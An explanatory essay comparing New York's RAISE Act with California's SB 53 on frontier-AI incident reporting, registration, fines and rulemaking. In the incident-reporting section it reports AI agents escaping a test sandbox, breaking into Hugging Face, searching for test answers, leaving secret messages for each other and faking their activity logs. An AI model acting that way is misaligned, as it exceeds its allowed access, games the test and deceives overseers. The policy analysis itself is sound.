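# Is New York's RAISE Act stronger than California's SB 53?

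## The claim, and the two laws it compares

The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California has a similar law, SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Both laws work mostly through disclosure. A company that trains a very large model must publish basic facts about it and report certain serious incidents to the state. The biggest of these companies must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

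New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and its two sponsors presented it as tougher than California's SB 53. In *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes told the New York political outlet City & State that the legislature had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Assemblymember Alex Bores said "we moved it beyond SB 53". Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), listed where they thought New York's law went further: a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a duty to report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, a new state office paid for by developers, safety plans written "in detail", wider access to incident reports, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

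Bores compared New York's law with California's, while Gounardes ranked it against every state's. In December 2025 the two comparisons were equivalent, because no third state had such a law. Two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), judged in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the New York law did not go further in substance than SB 53.

Illinois now has a law that is, at least on paper, stronger than New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. According to the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it has the same size thresholds, 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York's law. It also has whistleblower protections, which the RAISE Act lacks, and an annual audit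 requirement, which neither older law has. Large developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance and must publish the report with redactions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit "a significant step further" than California or New York. But the requirements for audits and published safety plans start only on 1 January 2028, a year after New York's law takes effect, so New York will have more duties in force than Illinois during 2027. After that, the wider claim that the RAISE Act is the "strongest in the country" is hard to defend, which leaves the comparison with California.

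### What both laws require

Both laws define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that a model can therefore cross the threshold after its original training run.

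A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

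Both laws address *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

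The events that a developer must report have a narrower definition. A *critical safety incident* is one of these four:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

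Only the deception case can count as a critical safety incident before any harm occurs. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, neither state counts the theft by itself.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report lists the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This information is not very relevant to how dangerous the model is. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety plan.

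Under both laws, a large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with that plan, called the *frontier AI framework*. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow from those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Both laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

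Some information goes to the state in confidence. Besides the incident reports, large frontier developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. Cooley's lawyers miss this small difference when they call the two rules matching.

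### How much New York copied

Most of this is the same in both states because New York took the words from California. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats all twelve definitions in the California statute, as copied in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). They appear in the same order and the same words, apart from cross-references and the style of numbers. New York adds four of its own, for terms such as "department" and "superintendent". The ten framework topics also follow California's order. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described the framework language as the same. It is very nearly the same, though New York has "handles" where California has "approaches", and adds the words "in detail".

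New York even seems to have copied a cross-reference by accident. SB 53 shields the internal-use summaries from public-records requests and cites its transparency section, which contains the duty to send them. The New York clause also cites the transparency section, but New York had moved that duty to the reporting section.

As worded, SB 53 covers slightly more than the RAISE Act. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemptions and no express territorial limit. The university exemption probably matters little, since a university would first have to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

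The thresholds the two laws share may also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. In New York, the new office's annual reports, starting in 2028, are to include recommended changes to the law, "if any". In both states, the legislature would still have to pass any changes.

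### From the June 2025 bill to the final text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed on 12 June 2025, predates SB 53 and has a different design. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered some smaller models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. It forbade a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

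Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". City & State reported that her opening offer was a complete rewrite nearly identical to SB 53. Industry lobbyists had been pressing for the same thing, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The governor treated her proposal as a best offer, the legislators could not accept it, and talks stalled for a time. The sponsors eventually took California's text as the base and won back several changes to it: the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger, stronger wording for safety plans, and an office with wider powers than California's agency. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that they also got a higher fine for repeat violations, where Hochul had reportedly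 wanted a flat $1 million.

However, Hochul signed the June bill unchanged on 19 December, and the agreed changes were not yet law. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second law, a *chapter amendment*, to revise it. Legislators introduced the amendment, S8828, on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repeals the whole article that the June bill created and replaces it with a new one.

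| | June 2025 bill, as signed in December | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Level of harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
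| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million |

The release ban is the largest loss because it was the only rule that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model, rather than just requiring the developer to explain itself. Developers also no longer have to put appropriate safeguards in place before release or keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division lost the right to see the safety plan on request with only the redactions that federal law requires, and the attorney general no longer has an express power to seek an injunction.

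The list of reportable incidents also shrank. Under the June bill, the theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model or the critical failure of a safety control was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if it injured no one.

The switch from computing cost to revenue also exempted some companies from the main duties. City & State cited heavily funded start-ups with little revenue and Chinese developers, which generally earn less. If these companies train a frontier model, they must still provide a transparency report and incident reports, but they don't need a framework.

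The overlapping texts misled some people who wrote about the law. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), published on the day legislators introduced the amendment, combined the agreed revenue threshold and lower fines with the release ban and the old definition of critical harm. Alston & Bird (2026) described the signed bill as it stood, with its $30 million fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* was more careful, noting that the agreed revisions were not yet in the enacted text.

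DWT's December article and Cooley's account of the final law make another mistake, which has lasted longer. Both say the bill Hochul signed requires an annual independent audit, and Cooley adds that it has a section protecting employees who report dangers. Both provisions were in the New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March of that year, but legislators dropped them before the June vote. Hochul's rewrite therefore cannot have removed the audit. An audit clause later appeared in Illinois, with some of the same wording as the abandoned New York draft.

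The June bill, with its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and fines in the tens of millions of dollars, was nominally in force for eight days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after becoming law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records that date. The amendment, which moved the start to 1 January 2027, did not become law until 27 March. Cooley, DWT and Wiley do not mention the gap in their accounts of the amendment. The gap probably changed nothing in practice, since the legislature had already passed the replacement.

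### Stronger than what?

City & State's headline called the agreed text "watered down" while its sponsors were celebrating it as the strongest law in the country. Both descriptions can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The sponsors were comparing the text with SB 53 and with the near-copy of SB 53 that Hochul had first offered them, while City & State was comparing it with the bill the legislature had passed in June. The agreed text's top fine is $3 million, which is higher than SB 53's $1 million but much lower than the June bill's $30 million.

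Neither ranking holds on every point. RAISE's final text is stricter than the June bill in some ways. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 casualties instead of 100, puts some duties on smaller developers, and requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But it lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

So the comparison with California has to go clause by clause, looking at what a developer must do, how soon, who checks, what the penalty is for a breach, and whether the duty is in force. On that last point California is currently ahead on every clause, because SB 53 has bound developers since the start of 2026, while New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirmed in mid-November.

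## Reporting incidents: 72 hours against 15 days

The RAISE Act's sponsors put the 72-hour deadline first on their list of improvements. Under SB 53, as GovBuddy reproduces it, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act gives the developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but only large ones can be fined for missing the deadline.

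### When the time starts to run

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it has confirmed every part of the legal definition, while the state could argue that discovery came earlier, when the company learned the underlying facts. New York's second trigger leaves less room for this dispute, because the deadline can start even if nobody at the company has formally concluded that an incident occurred.

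Suppose a developer learns facts at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. It confirms the incident on Friday 5 March. New York's report is due at 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, the day before the confirmation. California's is due on 16 March if Monday counts as the day of discovery, or on 20 March if Friday does. New York's deadline is 12 or 16 days earlier.

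Without the reasonable-belief trigger, New York's advantage would depend on how quickly the company confirmed an incident. If the investigation took three weeks, a report due 72 hours after confirmation would arrive later than one due 15 days after the first facts emerged. New York's clause joins its two triggers with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier", so a developer might claim it may use the later one. But belief nearly always comes before confirmation, so on that reading the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect. A cautious developer will count from the earlier date.

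A long time can pass between the first signs of an incident and firm conclusions about it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Irregular activity may fall well short of a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Still, because an investigation can last for weeks, the date the reporting period starts can matter more than the number of days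 allowed.

Early reporting also has a drawback, since a company may have to explain why an incident qualifies while it is still working out what happened. Both laws let the developer file an amended report later, but neither requires one, so New York could receive a thin report on the third day and nothing afterwards. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could ask for a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over, but New York requires only the early notice.

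The two states have the same rule for emergencies. Once a developer discovers that an incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be the office that receives ordinary reports. New York kept California's word "discovers" here, so its reasonable-belief trigger does not apply to emergencies.

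### The same four incidents

New York's shorter deadline applies to the same four types of incident as California's. Three of them count only once harm has happened: a breach of model weights that injures or kills someone, a loss of control that does the same, and a catastrophic risk that has come true.

Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little from reports of mass harm. That is mostly right for a disaster, but less so for a single injury. Officials might know that someone was hurt but not that an AI model was involved, and an earlier report could then help them prevent a second accident.

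The fourth type of incident, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, can serve as a warning before anyone is harmed. But it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard these conditions are to apply. SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was wrong to report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because in July the public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published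 an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the deception condition easier to satisfy.

The main obstacle to coverage is still the condition that the incident increase catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, and Arnold and Llerena think its connection to a future mass disaster is too remote to meet that condition easily. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law covers the incident.

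Cal OES was more definite. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

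If New York's office reads the same words the same way, a similar breach in 2027 would not start the 72-hour clock. The reasonable-belief trigger might help in borderline cases. Deception and increased risk are hard to prove, and a New York developer has to report once the facts support a reasonable belief in both, while a California developer could say that it never discovered an incident. That difference may matter more than the 12 days between the deadlines. But the trigger only lowers how certain a developer must be, and the suspected event must still fit the same narrow definition.

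Many serious events are not on the list. Even a theft of model weights that leads to hundreds of millions of dollars in property damage is not reportable if nobody is hurt. California has a wider definition that counts any property damage from such a theft, but uses it only to decide which employees its whistleblower chapter covers. A failed attempt to build a biological weapon with a model's help is also not on the list, because the risk has not come true. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts of this kind.

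Under Cal OES's reading, a model that escapes and breaks into another company's systems doesn't necessarily count either. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's, and none of the three triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's June 2025 bill would have covered more events like these.

Neither law's reporting duty covers incidents involving models trained with too little computing power to be frontier models, however serious the incident. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report these incidents voluntarily, but the RAISE Act omits that provision.

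California may widen its definition. Newsom's order, signed on 18 September 2026, asked state agencies for recommendations on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a proposal to expand incident reporting. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California could receive reports of incidents that New York does not, even though California gives developers five times as long to report.

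### After a report is filed

The reports are short. Both states must provide a way for developers and members of the public to submit the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that so little information would answer the important questions about an event like the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. New York's shorter deadline does not add any of these questions to the form.

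Neither law requires the developer to tell the public or the victim. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them that way. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches. The exemptions also cover the summaries of risk from internal use. A mistaken cross-reference makes New York's exemption slightly uncertain, but a court would probably treat it as a drafting error.

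The sponsors also claimed wider access to reports within government, and on this point the text supports them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the state may pass on | Incident reports and employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Who may receive it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
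| Trade secrets and security risks | The state must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |
| Staff access to material on internal use | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |

The important difference, shown in the first row, is where internal-use summaries can be sent. SB 53's sharing clause does not mention them, and another clause restricts access to them within Cal OES. New York's office can send them to other parts of government, and it must consider sending both the summaries and incident reports to the attorney general.

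Arnold and Llerena argue that this kind of information is especially relevant to national security and much less useful if it stays inside a state agency with limited authority. New York's rule is better by that argument, though it gives developers less assurance that their confidential material will stay within one office. A developer worried about this could write vaguer summaries.

Both states have also prepared for a possible federal reporting rule. Each agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and if it breaks that rule, it also breaks the state law. The agency must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

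New York also requires developers using this option to send the office copies of their federal reports when they file them. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that choose it. A federal rule allowing 15 days would match California's deadline but would probably not qualify as equivalent to New York's 72 hours. For now the option has little practical use, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

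### Regular summaries of internal risk

An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are supposed to reach the state regularly, and they cover models the public may not know exist. OpenAI had not released one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach.

New York is stricter about who sets the reporting schedule. In California, a developer that wanted to send its summaries once a year instead of every three months could tell Cal OES in writing, and the state would have to argue that a year was unreasonable. In New York, the three-month schedule continues unless the office agrees to a change. This difference may matter more in practice than the incident deadline, because the summaries are due whether or not there has been an injury or a disaster.

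In both states, however, the duty to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use has a weakness, because the reporting clauses set no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward companies for assessing less often or less carefully. The frontier AI framework limits this to some extent, since a large developer must describe how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description. But the developer writes the description, and New York's control over the schedule does not let its office control the quality of the assessments.

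### What California has received so far

The number of reports Cal OES has received in 2026 does not appear to be public. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents and developers can submit internal-use summaries, but the page gives no count of either.

If Snow's account is correct, the best-known incident of the year did not produce a required report. Mission Local reported that at the same August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark does not show that companies are breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that files no report had no qualifying incident or failed to report one.

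California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, blaming the company's lack of safeguards for the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

The first official figures should come from Cal OES, which must produce annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page, part of a register of reports owed to the legislature, lists that due date. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so they may show how often developers report, but not which ones did or what went wrong. New York's office must begin its own annual reports on 1 January 2028, with the same kind of combined incident data and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

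## The New York office, registration and fines

The office that will write New York's annual reports also has powers that no California agency has under SB 53. The RAISE Act places the office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, where it reports to the superintendent and implements the act. The act doesn't name the office, but the state has since named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

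The New York office handles incident reports and internal-risk summaries, as Cal OES does in California. It also registers large frontier developers, charges them for its costs and can make rules to carry out the act. GovBuddy's copy of SB 53 has no registration or fees. It lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate federal equivalents, so any other new requirement in California needs a new law.

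### Registration and fees

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section on registration, requires the statement to give every name the company does business under, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts who can answer questions from the government.

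The developer must also identify its owners. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more, and many have no such holder. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially. A private company that raises money often might have to file again each time a new investor reaches 5%.

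None of these items concerns safety. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could use the form to ask for more, such as how many frontier models a company has trained.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. This will be the first official record of which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. California has no such list, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who should be complying with SB 53. New York's list will leave out smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register, and any company that wrongly believes it falls below the revenue threshold.

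The fees are "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act. The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of companies, and it sets no cap. If the office cost $6 million a year and four developers split that equally, each would pay $1.5 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The same daily penalty applies if it fails to correct false information. DIGIT can impose these penalties without going to court, after giving notice and holding a hearing. For unpaid fees, it can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean that the developer pays double or only that the state recovers the original debt.

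The penalty written specifically for registration violations is a daily fine, although Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) linked registration to fines of $1 million and $3 million. The attorney general might be able to add a larger fine, since a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer must "transmit" under the act. The penalty clause also mistakenly refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, although a court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large developer.

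A fine of $1,000 a day is trivial for a very large company, so the ban on operating without registration matters only if the state can enforce it in some other way. The final act dropped the June bill's express power to seek an injunction, but it preserves remedies under other laws. One such law, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from breaking the law repeatedly or persistently. A developer that ignored registration for months could plausibly face such a case.

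### No power to test, audit or stop a release

Governor Hochul's December 2025 press release said the new office would "assess" large developers. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, took this to mean that the office would evaluate developers' compliance. In the New York State Senate's text of the act, however, "assess" refers to the fee. The act gives the office no express power to test a model, inspect a company, demand its internal records or audit it.

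The office also cannot stop a release on safety grounds. A developer meets the registration requirement by filing the statement and paying the fee, and the act gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete filing because it considers a model dangerous.

DFS has stronger powers under other laws, but they apply to the financial industry. It enforces New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, and Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top state regulator urged banks and insurers to consider updating their risk assessments when powerful AI models launch. The department could use this authority to press a bank about the AI it buys, which might influence the company selling it, but not to examine an AI developer that has no financial licence. Alston & Bird wrote that the RAISE Act "significantly expands" the department's authority.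 The act does widen the range of companies the department deals with, but the department will have much less power over AI developers than over banks.

Placing the office in a financial regulator may also help New York share safety reports with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows the office to send reports to "other governmental entities" and does not limit these to New York agencies. But New York's exemption from public-records requests would not bind another state, so developers would have to rely on that state's law or on an agreement between the regulators to keep their reports confidential.

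New York is also setting up a separate body to test models. On 10 November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will do "independent" testing of frontier systems and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Its researchers will study whether AI systems can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Chip Dispatch reported that the centre would help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

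The centre could make up for some of the office's missing powers, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to anything. The centre can study publicly available models. It would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, like one of those behind the Hugging Face breach.

### The fines

In both states the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for the same four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for each violation, including repeat violations, while New York's rises to $3 million after the first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

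| Number of violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $28 million |

New York's advantage therefore starts with the second violation and depends on what "subsequent" means, which the act does not settle. The table applies the higher maximum to every violation after the first. A developer could argue that it applies only to violations committed after a court has already penalised the developer. On that reading, three violations in a single lawsuit would cost at most $3 million in either state.

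Neither law explains how to count violations. A developer that skips four quarterly summaries has probably committed four violations, but one that goes a year without publishing a framework might have committed only one. Neither state has a daily fine for a continuing failure like that, so how a court counts violations could change the total fine more than the difference between $1 million and $3 million.

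All of these sums are small for the companies they target. For a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The leading developers are much larger. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, and the $365,000 penalty for a year without registration in less than four minutes. Even the $30 million maximum in the June 2025 bill would have been about five hours' revenue. At that size, the bad publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit are likely to deter a company more than the fine.

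Neither state imposes even these fines on smaller frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. New York's act bars private lawsuits over violations and preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else caused the harm. The office itself can enforce only registration and fees. DWT's description of the department as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" therefore overstates its enforcement power. Davis Polk, another law firm, more accurately writes that the office enforces "certain provisions".

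### New York's preparations in 2026

In her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, Hochul proposed DIGIT, an office with a much wider role than the RAISE Act required. She described it as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*. It would also coordinate the state's work on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, though the announcement did not detail its structure or authority. Tech:NYC (2026), a technology industry group, welcomed the proposal as a "clear, consistent framework".

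The wider role could bring the office more staff and political attention, or it could leave less of both for frontier AI, because the office would also handle problems that affect more people every day. The developers' fees partly protect the work on frontier AI, because they cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act. But state agencies generally cannot spend money the legislature has not appropriated, even when an industry reimburses the state.

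On 21 September, eight months after the address, Hochul named the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that he had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Hochul called him the new "sheriff of AI street", according to Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*.

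DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law when Gilman started, and more full-time staff were due to join over the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state's information technology and homeland security agencies were also helping.

The registration portal opened on 10 November. The legal deadline for developers to register is 1 January, although WRFA's headline and opening suggested that they would have to do so in November. Chip Dispatch reported that a spokesperson declined to detail what the state would do to companies that failed to register.

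A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. It will also help investigators elsewhere in her office and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way. The unit may matter as much to enforcement as DIGIT does, because the attorney general brings the cases that carry the largest fines.

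### The power to make rules

Section 1429 of the act authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The section also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that these would help safety and transparency. Its examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

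The office could write a rule to fix some of the weaknesses that New York copied from California. The rule could require a full report once an incident is over, and perhaps also information about events outside the four types of critical safety incident, such as a model escaping from a test without hurting anyone.

DIGIT might be able to write a rule that requires developers to send it unredacted frameworks. The act lets developers redact documents they publish under its transparency section, but that permission does not clearly extend to documents they send to the office under a separate rule. Developers would probably resist, because the act's exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and internal-use summaries but does not mention frameworks. They would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.

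On an optimistic reading, this power is New York's most durable advantage over California. Only the legislature can change a deadline or a fine, but DIGIT can add disclosure requirements as it learns which information is missing. It has a source of funding for the work and regular contact with the companies it regulates. If it uses the power well, the two laws could differ more each year, even without new legislation in either state.

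The more cautious reading starts with the statement that the office may "consider" additional requirements. A developer could argue that this is weaker than permission to impose them. That argument is not very strong, because the first part of the section already authorises rules, and the second part would achieve little if the office could consider requirements but not impose them. But the examples all concern information, so a rule that required independent audits, safety tests or approval before release would be much harder to defend than one that required information.

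New York's courts have enforced this kind of limit before. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's broad restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. One reason the court gave was that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer could make a similar argument against an audit rule, since legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE bill in 2025, or against a release ban, since they repealed one in 2026.

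The same limit probably applies to the "kill switch" that Hochul raised in September. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, describes it as a way for companies or the government to turn off a model in an emergency, and calls her interest an about-face after she had weakened the original bill. Hochul said only that the state was exploring the idea. Requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism goes well beyond requiring reports, so it would almost certainly need a new law. Clark reported on a new bill, the TERMINATOR Act, that would extend the state's AI safeguards.

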